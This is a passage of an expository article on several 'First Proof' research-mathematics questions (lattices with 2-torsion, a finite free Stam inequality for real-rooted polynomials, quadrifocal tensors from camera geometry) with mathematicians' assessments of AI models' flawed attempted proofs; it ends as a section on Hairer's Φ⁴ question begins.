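Every group with torsion contains an element of prime order, so the two theorems cover every lattice with torsion. A uniform lattice in a semisimple Lie group is the fundamental group of a closed manifold with a rationally acyclic universal cover exactly when it has no torsion. Fowler's theorem for odd torsion also covers rational homology manifolds, but the argument by Cappell, Weinberger and Yan for 2-torsion covers only manifolds.

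The result also applies to a problem about fixed points. In 2017, Weinberger studied periodic maps on rationally aspherical manifolds whose fundamental groups are uniform lattices. He proved that a map of odd period has a fixed point if it lifts to a map of the same period on the universal cover. For even periods, the difficulty was again the half turn. The answer to Question 7 settles period 2 for closed manifolds, because if such a map had no fixed point, the quotient would be a closed manifold of the kind the answer rules out.

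Both results belong to a programme to deduce the properties of an aspherical manifold from its fundamental group. The Borel conjecture, that the fundamental group determines a closed aspherical manifold completely, concerns uniqueness, and Wall's question is the corresponding question about existence. Borel showed that if a circle acts effectively on a closed aspherical manifold, the manifold's fundamental group has a nontrivial centre. *Closed Aspherical Manifolds with Center* (Cappell, Weinberger and Yan, 2011) disproved the conjectured converse by giving examples, in every dimension above 7, of manifolds whose fundamental group has a nontrivial centre but which have no such action.

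Weinberger's book leaves open whether every torsion-free group with rational Poincaré duality and suitable finiteness properties is the fundamental group of a rational homology manifold with a rationally acyclic universal cover. Weinberger thinks this is unlikely, and does not believe that the answer to Wall's question is yes either. As of December 2026, the short proof in the First Proof paper appears to be the only public proof of the theorem for involutions, and nobody seems to have published a correction.

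### The internal tests

According to Weinberger's comments in Abouzaid and colleagues, the models relied on the same false lemma with both prompts. His counterexample is a translation of the line, such as $x\mapsto x+1$. It has no fixed point, yet its Lefschetz number is 1 in the usual sense and −1 in the sense the models used.

The correct theorem requires compactness. Topospaces' *Rationally acyclic compact polyhedron has fixed-point property* states that every continuous map from a rationally acyclic compact polyhedron to itself has a fixed point. This does not apply to Question 7, because the universal cover of a closed manifold with an infinite fundamental group is never compact. If the theorem held without compactness, the question would be easy, since an element of order 2 would fix a point of the universal cover, and only the identity element of a fundamental group can do that.

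The models' proofs used only two properties of the hypothetical manifold, that it is equivalent to a finite complex and that it satisfies Poincaré duality. Fowler's complex for $\pi_1(N)\times\Gamma$ has both properties, with rational coefficients, and its fundamental group is a uniform lattice with 2-torsion. A valid proof from those properties alone would rule out Fowler's complex, which exists, so a better lemma could not have fixed the approach.

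Some answers assumed that the Euler characteristic of a double cover is always twice that of the original space. This is true for finite complexes, where the cover has twice as many cells, but it can fail for infinite ones, even if their rational homology is finite. Weinberger describes a three-dimensional example in which both the space and its double cover are rationally acyclic, so each has Euler characteristic 1. *A First Proof Sprint* includes a public attempt that makes the opposite error, answering yes by claiming that surgery can turn one of Fowler's finite complexes into a closed manifold.

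## Srivastava's question on polynomials with real roots (Question 4)

Nikhil Srivastava asks whether an inequality that information theorists have long known for sums of independent random variables also holds for polynomials whose roots are all real. The answer is yes. The proof follows an argument from 1965, with a replacement for one step that makes no sense for polynomials.

### Stam's inequality for random variables

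Suppose a random variable $X$ has a smooth, positive density $f$. Its score at a point is $f'/f$, which measures how steeply the density rises or falls there relative to its height. The Fisher information of $X$ is the average of the squared score,

$$I_X=\int\frac{f'(x)^2}{f(x)}\,dx .$$

Narrow densities have high Fisher information. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) variable with variance $\sigma^2$ it is $1/\sigma^2$, so $1/I$ is a measure of spread. When we add independent random variables, their variances add. Stam proved that $1/I$ grows by at least as much as addition would give. Gibilisco and Isola, in *Fisher information and Stam inequality on a finite group*, write his inequality as

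$$\frac1{I_{X+Y}}\ge\frac1{I_X}+\frac1{I_Y},$$

with equality only when $X$ and $Y$ are Gaussian.

Nelson Blachman's proof of 1965 begins with the score of the sum $Z=X+Y$. He noticed that the score of $Z$ at a point $z$ is the average score of $X$ over all the cases in which $X+Y=z$. It is also the average score of $Y$ over those cases. So for any numbers $a$ and $b$, the score of $Z$ times $a+b$ is a conditional average of $a$ times the score of $X$ plus $b$ times the score of $Y$. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and averaging over $z$ then gives

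$$(a+b)^2I_Z\le a^2I_X+b^2I_Y .$$

The cross term is zero because $X$ and $Y$ are independent and each score averages to zero. Setting $a=1/I_X$ and $b=1/I_Y$ gives Stam's inequality.

### Convolving two polynomials

A monic polynomial (one with leading coefficient 1) of degree $n$ with real roots amounts to a list of $n$ numbers. Finite free convolution is a way of adding two such lists. Let $p$ have roots $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$ and $q$ have roots $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_n$. Pair each root of $p$ with a different root of $q$, add the two numbers in each pair, and form the polynomial that has the $n$ sums as its roots. The convolution is the average of these polynomials over all $n!$ pairings $\pi$:

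$$(p\boxplus_n q)(x)=\frac1{n!}\sum_{\pi}\prod_{i=1}^n\bigl(x-\alpha_i-\beta_{\pi(i)}\bigr).$$

The factor $1/n!$ keeps the result monic. The reference solution omits it from this formula, which is fine because a constant factor does not change the roots.

For example, $x^2-1$ and $x^2-4$ have roots $\pm1$ and $\pm2$. Pairing 1 with 2 and −1 with −2 gives the sums $\pm3$ and the polynomial $x^2-9$. The other pairing gives $x^2-1$. The convolution is the average of these two polynomials, $x^2-5$.

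The average of two polynomials with only real roots can have no real roots. For example, the average of $(x-1)(x-2)$ and $(x-3)(x-4)$ is $x^2-5x+7$. But Joseph Walsh proved in 1922 that if $p$ and $q$ have only real roots, so does their average over pairings, $p\boxplus_n q$.

Modern interest in the operation comes from random matrices. Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava (2022) proved in *Finite free convolutions of polynomials* that it is an expected characteristic polynomial. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are the roots of $p$ and $q$, and we rotate $B$ at random and add it to $A$. The eigenvalues of the sum depend on the rotation, and in the example they can be anything from $\pm1$ to $\pm3$. But the average of the characteristic polynomial over all rotations is exactly $p\boxplus_n q$.

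Gribinski, in *Rectangular finite free probability theory*, compares this definition with a theorem of Dan Voiculescu on very large matrices. As the matrices grow, the eigenvalue distribution of the randomly rotated sum converges to a limit that depends only on the eigenvalue distributions of $A$ and $B$. Voiculescu founded free probability, which studies this limiting kind of addition. Finite free probability is the version for a fixed $n$, with polynomials in place of probability distributions.

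### The question in low degrees

For a polynomial with distinct real roots $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, the score of a root is the sum of the reciprocals of its signed distances from the others. The finite free Fisher information is the sum of the squared scores:

$$\Phi_n(p)=\sum_{i}\Bigl(\sum_{j\ne i}\frac1{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\Bigr)^2=2\sum_{i<j}\frac1{(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)^2}.$$

The second form follows because the cross terms cancel. Crowded roots make $\Phi_n$ large, and for a repeated root it is infinite. Srivastava's question is whether

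$$\frac1{\Phi_n(p\boxplus_n q)}\ge\frac1{\Phi_n(p)}+\frac1{\Phi_n(q)}$$

for all monic real-rooted $p$ and $q$ of degree $n$. Dimitri Shlyakhtenko had conjectured that it is true.

For $n=2$ the two sides are always equal. If the roots are a distance $d$ apart, $1/\Phi_2=d^2/2$. In the example above, the distances are 2, 4 and $2\sqrt5$, so $1/\Phi_2$ is 2 for $x^2-1$, 8 for $x^2-4$ and 10 for their convolution.

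In degree three the two sides are usually unequal. Let $p$ and $q$ both be $x^3-7x+6$, whose roots are −3, 1 and 2. The scores are −0.45, −0.75 and 1.2, so $\Phi_3=2.205$ and the right side is $2/2.205$, or about 0.91. The convolution is $x^3-14x+12$, with roots near −4.11, 0.91 and 3.20, and the left side is about 2.01.

Cubics are still simple enough for a direct proof. Shifting $p$ or $q$ changes no distances, so we can assume that the roots of each add up to zero. For $x^3-Px+Q$, a short calculation gives

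$$\frac1{\Phi_3}=\frac{2P}9-\frac{3Q^2}{2P^2},$$

and convolution simply adds the values of $P$ and the values of $Q$. The first terms then balance, leaving

$$\Bigl(\frac{Q_1+Q_2}{P_1+P_2}\Bigr)^2\le\Bigl(\frac{Q_1}{P_1}\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\frac{Q_2}{P_2}\Bigr)^2 .$$

The values of $P$ are positive, so the fraction on the left lies between $Q_1/P_1$ and $Q_2/P_2$. Its square is therefore at most the larger of their squares, and the inequality holds. Equality requires $Q_1=Q_2=0$.

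From degree four onwards, the coefficients no longer just add. For two quartics, each with roots summing to zero, the constant term of the convolution also includes a sixth of the product of the two $x^2$ coefficients. A general proof has to work with the roots, and there is usually no formula for the roots of a convolution.

### Scores as velocities

Srivastava wrote the reference solution with Jorge Garza Vargas and Zack Stier. They modeled it on Blachman's argument, whose central step averages over the cases in which $X+Y=z$. There are no such cases here, because the roots of a convolution do not come from two random quantities that occur together, so the proof uses a derivative instead.

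They let each polynomial evolve under the reverse heat flow

$$p_t=e^{-\frac t2\frac{d^2}{dx^2}}p=p-\frac t2p''+\frac{t^2}8p''''-\cdots,$$

a finite sum, since repeated differentiation eventually gives zero. The flow pushes the roots apart. For example, $x^2-1$ becomes $x^2-1-t$, with roots $\pm\sqrt{1+t}$. Differentiating the equation $p_t(\alpha_i(t))=0$ shows that the root $\alpha_i$ starts to move with velocity

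$$\frac{p''(\alpha_i)}{2p'(\alpha_i)}=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac1{\alpha_i-\alpha_j},$$

which is its score. In the example, the root at 1 starts with velocity 1/2, and its distance from the other root is 2.

Convolution commutes with the flow. If $p$ evolves for time $at$ and $q$ for time $bt$, their convolution is what $p\boxplus_n q$ becomes after time $(a+b)t$. Now let $\gamma$ be the list of roots of $p\boxplus_n q$ and let $J$ be its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of these $n$ output roots with respect to the $2n$ input roots. Writing $s$ for the list of scores, the chain rule gives

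$$J\bigl(a\,s(\alpha),\,b\,s(\beta)\bigr)=(a+b)\,s(\gamma).$$

So $J$ turns the scores of $p$ and $q$ into the scores of the convolution, as the conditional average did for random variables. The full paper, *Finite Free Information Inequalities* (Garza-Vargas, Srivastava and Stier, 2026), shows that the half of $J$ belonging to $p$ has no negative entries and that each of its rows and columns sums to 1. The same is true of the half belonging to $q$. Each half therefore also resembles a conditional average, because it replaces a list of scores with weighted averages of them. Treating the halves separately proves only that $\Phi_n(p\boxplus_n q)\le\Phi_n(p)$, which is weaker than the conjecture.

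### Why the Jacobian cannot stretch the scores

The missing ingredient is the bound

$$\|J(u,v)\|^2\le\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$$

for all lists $u$ and $v$ whose entries each add up to zero. Scores satisfy this condition, because each term $1/(\alpha_i-\alpha_j)$ cancels against $1/(\alpha_j-\alpha_i)$. The condition is necessary. Moving all $2n$ input roots by 1 moves every output root by 2, and the left side would be $4n$ against $2n$ on the right.

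To prove the bound, let the input roots move in straight lines, $\alpha+tu$ and $\beta+tv$. The variance of a list of roots is the average squared distance from its mean, and finite free convolution adds variances, just as independent random variables do. Differentiating this rule twice at $t=0$ gives

$$\|J(u,v)\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-\sum_{i=1}^n\gamma_i\gamma_i'' .$$

So the bound holds if the last sum is never negative.

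A homogeneous polynomial in several variables is hyperbolic in the direction of a vector $e$ if it is positive at $e$ and has only real roots along every line parallel to $e$. The determinant of a symmetric matrix is hyperbolic in the direction of the identity matrix because symmetric matrices have real eigenvalues. The sum of the $k$ largest eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix is a convex function of the matrix. In 2001 Heinz Bauschke and three co-authors, building on work by Lars Gårding, proved that the sum of the $k$ largest roots is also convex for every hyperbolic polynomial.

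If we treat $x$ and all the roots $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ as variables, the average over pairings is a homogeneous polynomial in $2n+1$ variables. Walsh's theorem makes it hyperbolic in the $x$ direction. So if the output roots are in decreasing order, the sum $\sigma_k=\gamma_1+\cdots+\gamma_k$ is convex in the input roots, and $\sigma_k''\ge0$ along any straight-line motion. The sum of all the output roots is just the sum of all the input roots, so $\sigma_n''=0$. Rearranging then gives

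$$\sum_{i=1}^n\gamma_i\gamma_i''=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(\gamma_k-\gamma_{k+1})\,\sigma_k''\ge0 .$$

The rest is Blachman's last step. Applying the bound to the scores gives

$$(a+b)^2\,\Phi_n(p\boxplus_n q)\le a^2\,\Phi_n(p)+b^2\,\Phi_n(q),$$

and setting $a=1/\Phi_n(p)$ and $b=1/\Phi_n(q)$ finishes the proof for distinct roots. For repeated roots, the reference solution first applies the operator $(1-\varepsilon\,d/dx)^n$, which separates them, and then lets $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero.

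### A conjecture from 2015

Unlike most of the First Proof questions, Question 4 is a main theorem of its paper, which would have little content without it. Spielman, by contrast, could drop his lemma from a paper without loss. Garza-Vargas and colleagues trace the conjecture to a personal communication from Shlyakhtenko at a Berkeley workshop in 2015, so it had been open for about a decade.

Shlyakhtenko's idea was that finite free probability should have its own information theory, with counterparts of the classical inequalities. A second conjecture, which Aurelien Gribinski published in 2019, concerned entropy. For polynomials, entropy is the average logarithm of the distances between roots, so it amounts to the discriminant, the product of the squared distances. Garza-Vargas and colleagues deduce Gribinski's conjecture from the Stam inequality by following both sides along the heat flow:

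$$\operatorname{Disc}(p\boxplus_n q)^{1/N}\ge\operatorname{Disc}(p)^{1/N}+\operatorname{Disc}(q)^{1/N},\qquad N=\frac{n(n-1)}2 .$$

In the cubic example, $p$ and $q$ each have discriminant 400, and their convolution has discriminant 7,088. The left side is the cube root of 7,088, about 19.2, and the right side is twice the cube root of 400, about 14.7.

They also compare a polynomial with its derivative. To make different degrees comparable, they multiply $\Phi_n$ by $4/(n(n-1)^2)$, which does not affect the Stam inequality. Differentiating a polynomial and rescaling the result to restore the original variance never increases this normalised information. For $x^3-7x+6$ it falls from 0.735 to about 0.214.

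On polynomials of degree at most $n$, every differential operator that preserves real-rootedness amounts to convolution with some real-rooted $q$, so results like these apply to such operators in general. Marcel Riesz showed about a century ago that differentiation never shrinks the smallest distance between roots, and the same is true of convolution. In the cubic example, the smallest distance grows from 1 to about 2.3. The new inequalities concern all the distances at once.

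Letting $n$ go to infinity in the theorems also gives new proofs of known results in free probability, including Voiculescu's free Stam inequality of 1998 and the free entropy power inequality that he and Stanislaw Szarek proved in 1996. Taking the limit of the Fisher information is delicate because moving many roots by tiny amounts can change $\Phi_n$ considerably, so the paper takes the limit of the entropies instead and recovers the Fisher information by differentiating.

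### When the two sides are equal

The Hermite polynomials $x^2-1$, $x^3-3x$, $x^4-6x^2+3$ and so on are the analogues of Gaussians here. The reverse heat flow produces them from $x^n$, and convolving with a rescaled one has the same effect as running the flow. Convolving two rescaled Hermite polynomials gives another one, and the Stam inequality holds with equality in that case. This explains the low-degree cases, since every quadratic with distinct real roots is a shifted and rescaled copy of $x^2-1$, and the cubics with $Q=0$ are rescaled copies of $x^3-3x$.

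The first version of the paper, from February 2026, left open whether there were other cases of equality. Comments from two referees prompted the authors to add a proof in July that Hermite polynomials are the only cases of equality with distinct roots. Hashemi and Hyun (2026) proved the same result independently in *When Finite Free Curves Split*.

Hashemi and Hyun also found another proof of the Stam inequality itself. They use a theorem of William Helton and Victor Vinnikov, which writes any hyperbolic polynomial in three variables as a determinant. As the input roots move in straight lines, the output roots are then the eigenvalues of $A+tB$ for two fixed symmetric matrices. In coordinates where $A$ is diagonal, the diagonal entries of $B$ are the starting velocities of the output roots. Because variances add, the squares of all the entries of $B$ add up to $\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$. Hence

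$$\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-\|J(u,v)\|^2$$

is the sum of the squares of the off-diagonal entries, which obviously cannot be negative. Garza-Vargas and colleagues had expected a proof by matrix analysis to exist, but had found one only for derivatives.

Degree two illustrates the difference. Suppose both inputs have roots $\pm1/\sqrt2$, so that the output roots are $\pm1$. If only the roots of $q$ spread, each at speed $\sqrt2$, then $\|v\|^2=4$. The output roots follow the curves $\pm\sqrt{(1+t)^2+t^2}$, and the squares of their starting velocities add up to only 2. If both pairs spread at speed $1/\sqrt2$, the output roots are $\pm(1+t)$, and both $\|v\|^2$ and the sum of the squared output velocities equal 2.

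Equality thus requires the output roots to move in straight lines. Hashemi and Hyun show, by counting where such lines can cross, that this happens only if both inputs expand or contract about their means at the same rate, apart from shifts. In the Stam inequality, the roots move with velocities proportional to their scores, so equality forces each score to be proportional to the root's distance from the mean. Only Hermite polynomials have that property. Garza-Vargas and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that a cone associated with the hyperbolic polynomial has no flat faces.

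In the week before the reference solutions came out in 2026, OpenAI produced a quite different proof of the theorem, which the Archon project has formalised in Lean. *Spectral Structure in Finite Free Information Inequalities and $p$-Stam Phase Transitions* (2026) replaces the squares in the Fisher information with other powers. It conjectures that the corresponding inequality holds for exponents above 1 and up to 2, and gives counterexamples for every larger exponent tested.

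### The internal tests

Only one answer in the internal tests attempted degree four or higher. GPT-5.2 Pro produced it with the prompt that discouraged web searches. According to Srivastava's comments in Abouzaid and colleagues, the model wrote three pages of standard facts and then tried to adapt Blachman's proof, a sensible plan that the human authors shared. The model also had to find a substitute for the conditional average, and looked for one in the random-matrix description of $r=p\boxplus_n q$.

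It collected some facts about $r(x)$ for large $x$, far from the roots. It then claimed that $\Phi_n(r)$ could be read off from the residues of $(r'/r)'$ at the roots of $r$, and that a calculation with residues would complete the proof. The residue of a function at a point is the coefficient of $1/(x-\gamma)$ in its expansion there. But

$$\Bigl(\frac{r'}r\Bigr)'=-\sum_i\frac1{(x-\gamma_i)^2},$$

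so every one of those residues is zero, whatever the value of $\Phi_n(r)$. The model gave no details of the final calculation.

Srivastava points out that correcting this step would not have saved the argument. The argument used only the scores of $r$, although the inequality compares $r$ with $p$ and $q$. It also did not use the fact that convolution preserves real roots, and without real roots the inequality can fail. For example, $x^3-2x+1$ has real roots, $x^3+x$ has roots 0 and $\pm i$, and their convolution is $x^3-x+1$. If we apply the formula for $\Phi_3$ to the complex roots as well, the left side is about −1.28 and the right side about −0.15.

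## Kileel's question on tensors from camera geometry (Question 9)

Joe Kileel asks for a set of polynomial equations that test whether the unknown scale factors on a large collection of tensors have a particular simple form. The tensors come from computer vision, where the unknown scale factors are an obstacle to reconstructing a scene from photographs, but he stated the question as pure algebra, without mentioning cameras.

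### Cameras as matrices

A camera can be modeled by a $3\times4$ matrix $A$. Multiplying $A$ by a point in space, written as $(X,Y,Z,1)$, gives three numbers, and dividing the first two by the third gives the point's position in the photograph. The simplest camera matrix, the identity with a column of zeros added on the right, sends the point $(2,4,2)$ to the position $(1,2)$. In general, the matrix combines the camera's location, the direction it faces and settings such as focal length. Because of the division, $A$ and $5A$ describe the same camera.

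Structure from motion is the problem of recovering the cameras and the shape of the scene from the photographs alone. The usual starting point is a feature, such as the corner of a window, that software has matched across several photographs. Miao, Lerman and Kileel (2026), in *Going Beyond Pairs*, derive the constraint for four photographs. Each photograph gives three linear equations, so there are twelve equations in eight unknowns, namely the four coordinates of the point and one scale per photograph. The equations have a nonzero solution, so every $8\times8$ minor of their matrix is zero. (A minor is the determinant of a square submatrix.) The minors that use two rows from each camera relate the four image positions, and their coefficients are the determinants

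$$Q^{(\alpha\beta\gamma\delta)}_{ijk\ell}=\det\begin{pmatrix}\text{row }i\text{ of }A^{(\alpha)}\\ \text{row }j\text{ of }A^{(\beta)}\\ \text{row }k\text{ of }A^{(\gamma)}\\ \text{row }\ell\text{ of }A^{(\delta)}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each index runs from 1 to 3, so there are 81 of these numbers for any four cameras $\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\delta$. Together they form the quadrifocal tensor.

### The unknown scales

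If a tensor satisfies the equations for the matched features, so does any nonzero multiple of it, so photographs determine each quadrifocal tensor only up to an unknown nonzero factor $\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}$. Five cameras give $5^4=625$ tensors, including those that use a camera more than once. The five tensors that use a single camera four times are zero, because a camera has only three rows and so some row must appear twice in the determinant, which leaves 620 unknown factors.

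Some choices of factors do no harm. Suppose that

$$\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}=u_\alpha v_\beta w_\gamma x_\delta$$

whenever the four cameras are not all the same. Then the scaled tensors are what we would get by multiplying camera $\alpha$ by $u_\alpha$ wherever it comes first, camera $\beta$ by $v_\beta$ wherever it comes second, and so on. A multiple of a camera matrix is still the same camera, so nothing is lost. With five cameras, twenty numbers then account for all 620 factors.

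Kileel asks for polynomials in the entries of the scaled tensors that are all zero exactly when $\lambda$ factors in this way. The polynomials must not depend on the camera matrices, which are unknown when the test is needed. Their degrees must not depend on the number of cameras $n$, so 500 photographs may need more equations than 5 photographs do, but not equations of higher degree. The polynomials need to work only for $n\ge5$ generic cameras. "Generic" means that they may fail for cameras that satisfy some polynomial equation, which randomly chosen cameras almost surely do not.

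### One large tensor

The answer is yes. Daniel Miao, Gilad Lerman and Kileel combine all the quadrifocal tensors as blocks of one $3n\times3n\times3n\times3n$ tensor $\mathbf Q$ in the reference solution, which Abouzaid and colleagues printed. They then flatten $\mathbf Q$, which means rearranging its entries into a matrix. One index labels the rows and the other three label the columns, so there are four flattenings, each of size $3n\times27n^3$ ($15\times3375$ for five cameras).

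Such a matrix could have rank 15, but each flattening of $\mathbf Q$ has rank at most 4, however many cameras there are. To see this, stack the camera matrices into a single matrix $\mathbf A$ with $3n$ rows and four columns. The usual formula for a $4\times4$ determinant, a sum of 24 signed products, then becomes

$$\mathbf Q_{pqrs}=\sum_{a,b,c,d=1}^{4}\mathcal C_{abcd}\,\mathbf A_{pa}\,\mathbf A_{qb}\,\mathbf A_{rc}\,\mathbf A_{sd}.$$

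Here $p,q,r,s$ run from 1 to $3n$ and index the rows of $\mathbf A$, and $\mathcal C$ is a $4\times4\times4\times4$ tensor whose only nonzero entries are the 24 signs. Every column of a flattening is therefore a combination of the four columns of $\mathbf A$, so the flattening has rank at most 4. Writing a tensor as a core multiplied by a matrix along each index is called a Tucker decomposition. Question 10 uses the CP decomposition instead.

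A matrix has rank at most 4 exactly when all its $5\times5$ minors are zero. These minors are Kileel's polynomials. They have degree 5 for every $n$, and their formulas do not involve the cameras. For five cameras, each flattening has about $10^{19}$ of them, which is far too many to compute one by one. In practice, one would find the rank from the singular values instead.

One direction of the proof is now easy. If $\lambda$ factors, scaling the tensors multiplies each row of the first flattening by $u_\alpha$ and each column by $v_\beta w_\gamma x_\delta$. These factors are nonzero, so the rank does not change. The same is true of the other three flattenings, so all the minors stay zero.

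### Why rank 4 forces the scales to factor

For the converse, suppose that the scaled tensor still has rank at most 4 in every flattening. Rescaling the cameras sets $\lambda_{\alpha111}$, and every other factor with exactly three indices equal to 1, to 1. Miao and his co-authors then choose $5\times5$ submatrices whose determinants restrict the remaining factors.

Each submatrix uses all three rows of camera 1 and two rows of another camera $\alpha$. In the first one, every scale factor in the top three rows is 1. In the bottom two rows, the factor is $\mu=\lambda_{\alpha\alpha11}$ in the first column and $\nu=\lambda_{\alpha1\beta1}$ in the other four. Every term of the determinant uses one entry from each of the bottom rows, so it contains either $\nu^2$ or $\mu\nu$. If $\mu=\nu$, the submatrix is an unscaled one with its bottom rows multiplied by a common factor, and its determinant is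 zero. The determinant must therefore be

$$s\,\nu(\nu-\mu),$$

where $s$ is a polynomial in the entries of the camera matrices. The factor $\nu$ is not zero, so if $s$ is not zero either, then $\mu=\nu$.

It remains to show that $s$ is nonzero for generic cameras. One example is enough, because a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere can vanish only on a thin set of exceptions. The reference solution checks a random example by computer, but this case is small enough to do by hand. Let camera 1 be the simplest camera, and let cameras $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both have the rows $(0,0,0,1)$, $(1,0,1,1)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$. The submatrix is then

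$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0&0\\0&-\nu&0&0&0\\-\mu&0&\nu&\nu&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and its determinant is $\nu(\nu-\mu)$, so $s=1$.

By symmetry, all the factors with exactly two indices equal to 1 have the same value, $c$. Two more submatrices determine the remaining factors. In each, the ratio of the lower scale factor to the upper one must be the same in the first column as in the others.

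- With one index equal to 1, the first column has $c$ above $\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma1}$, and the others have 1 above $c$. So $\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma1}=c^2$.
- With no index equal to 1, the first column has $c^2$ above $\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}$, and the others again have 1 above $c$. So $\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}=c^3$, provided the four indices are not all the same.

Computer checks again show that the polynomials in front are not identically zero. Finally, setting $u=v=w=(1,c,\dots,c)$ and $x=(1/c,1,\dots,1)$ gives all these values. For example, $\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma1}=c\cdot c\cdot c\cdot\tfrac1c=c^2$.

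### The three-camera theorem of 2024

Kileel's question is the four-camera version of a theorem proved in *Tensor-Based Synchronization and the Low-Rankness of the Block Trifocal Tensor*, a 2024 paper by Miao, Lerman and Kileel for the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The paper studies trifocal tensors, which relate three photographs. Their entries are again $4\times4$ determinants, but with two rows from the first camera and one from each of the others. The large tensor made from them has flattenings of rank 6, 4 and 4. The 6 appears because two rows of a four-column matrix have six $2\times2$ minors. For at least four generic cameras, these ranks force the scale factors to have the form $\alpha_i\beta_j\gamma_k$. The proof also uses submatrices with zero determinant, extending a technique from a similar result about matrices.

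The theorem suggests recovering the cameras by finding scales that bring the ranks down to 6, 4 and 4, then taking the four leading singular vectors of the second or third flattening. These vectors give the cameras up to a $4\times4$ change of coordinates that no method can determine from the images alone.

Real measurements contain errors, and many of the blocks are missing because the three photographs have too few features in common. The algorithm in the 2024 paper therefore repeats three operations:

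1. Replace the current tensor with an approximation of low rank, found from the leading singular vectors of each flattening.
2. Rescale every measured block to match the approximation as closely as possible.
3. Fill the missing blocks with the approximation's values.

The theorem guarantees the right scales only for exact data. The authors had no proof that the algorithm converges, and they stop it when the scales suddenly jump.

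They tested it on the EPFL photographs, a standard benchmark, and on Photo Tourism, which consists of internet photographs of landmarks. They reduced each Photo Tourism collection to at most 225 cameras and compared the results with those of two methods based on pairs of photographs. The errors in camera location were competitive on 8 of the 14 collections. The new method located cameras better on 6 of the 8 collections where more than 60% of the trifocal tensors were available, but on only 2 of the other 6. It estimated the cameras' directions less accurately than one of the pairwise methods did.

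Another experiment used 20 simulated cameras and matched only lines. The mean error in direction was 0.61 degrees, but the experiment used the true tensors to correct the signs of the scales. Being able to work from lines alone is an advantage of trifocal tensors, since lines alone do not determine the matrix that relates two photographs.

### The four-camera paper

The 2024 paper ended with a plan to study quadrifocal tensors. The result was *QuadSync* (Miao, Lerman and Kileel, 2026), which came out in the same month as the First Proof questions and then appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference. It contains the answer to Question 9 as a theorem, with the same proof.

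Algebraists had already studied quadrifocal tensors, but mostly one at a time. Oeding (2015), in *The Quadrifocal Variety*, found that the simplest polynomial relations among the entries of a single tensor are 600 cubics. Kileel's degree-5 relations connect the tensors of different groups of cameras, so they can fix the relative scales.

Using four cameras at a time also helps when the cameras lie on a straight line, as they nearly do on a car driving down a road. The table gives the ranks of the flattenings when the scales are right and the cameras are not all in the same place.

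| Photographs per measurement | Size of the combined array | Usual ranks | Ranks for cameras on a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3n\times3n$ | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | $3n\times3n\times3n$ | 6, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 4 |
| 4 | $3n\times3n\times3n\times3n$ | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |

In the four-camera case, a rank can fall below 4 only if every camera matrix sends the same nonzero vector to zero. A camera matrix sends only the vectors representing its own location to zero, so all the cameras would have to be in the same place. Miao and colleagues simulated cameras on a line, with 1% noise and every group of four measured, and recovered the directions with a mean error of 0.23 degrees.

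The new algorithm estimates scales and cameras together, keeping the core $\mathcal C$ fixed and limiting the influence of badly wrong measurements. It or a variant that also uses pairs and triples had the lowest or close to the lowest location error on 7 of 11 collections from the ETH3D benchmark and 4 of 6 from EPFL. In one EPFL collection of eleven photographs, with 77% of the blocks available, the mean location error was 0.0002, against 0.0095 for the best competitor. In an ETH3D collection with only 8% of the blocks available, the error was 0.46, against 0.0075 for the best competitor.

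In these experiments, Miao and colleagues first estimated trifocal tensors, discarded groups of four cameras whose estimates disagreed too much, and computed the quadrifocal tensors from the rest. Some of the improvement may come from this filtering. The experiments do not test quadrifocal tensors estimated directly from images, for which there is little practical software.

Computation time is another limitation, because the combined tensor has $81n^4$ entries. A simulation with 30 cameras took about 28 minutes. Splitting the cameras into three overlapping groups reduced this to two and a half minutes. *Trifocal Tensors in Three-View Geometry* (2026) reports that other techniques dominate practical reconstruction, including bundle adjustment, which refines the cameras and the scene together. The theorem behind Question 9 is complete, but its practical value depends on better ways to measure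 the tensors.

### The internal tests

The best answer in the internal tests was essentially correct and came from the prompt that discouraged web searches. It used the same $5\times5$ minors as the reference solution but gave a different proof that they suffice. Kileel, commenting in Abouzaid and colleagues, describes its last part as "somewhat fidgety".

The proof uses the four-dimensional space spanned by the columns of $\mathbf A$. For generic cameras, the only way to rescale the cameras separately without changing this space is to multiply them all by the same number. For any fixed choice of the last three indices of $\mathbf Q$, not all equal, the corresponding columns of the first flattening already span the whole space, so scaling them by $\lambda$ gives a rescaled copy of it. If the entire scaled flattening still has rank 4, all these copies must coincide. The factors for one choice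 of the last three indices are then a constant multiple of those for any other choice, so $u_\alpha$ factors out of $\lambda_{\alpha\beta\gamma\delta}$. Repeating this for the other flattenings factors out $v$, $w$ and $x$. This single argument replaces the hand-picked submatrices, though the zero blocks must be handled separately.

Other runs concluded that no such polynomials exist. Kileel thought they had become confused about the set-up partway through. He also noted that a model that found and understood the 2024 paper would have a head start, since the large tensor, its low rank and the use of minors all carry over from three cameras to four. A model could have had this head start even when web searches were discouraged, because the paper had been public for more than a year and may have been in its training data.

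## Hairer's question on a measure from quantum field theory (Question 1)

Martin Hairer asks how adding a fixed smooth function changes the law of the Φ⁴ field, a random field from quantum field theory, on a three-dimensional space. For the simplest random fields, the new law is equivalent to the old one, meaning that the same events have probability zero under both. For the Φ⁴ field, the two laws are mutually singular, so one perfectly observed sample is enough to tell whether the function was added, however small it is.

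### The Φ⁴ measure

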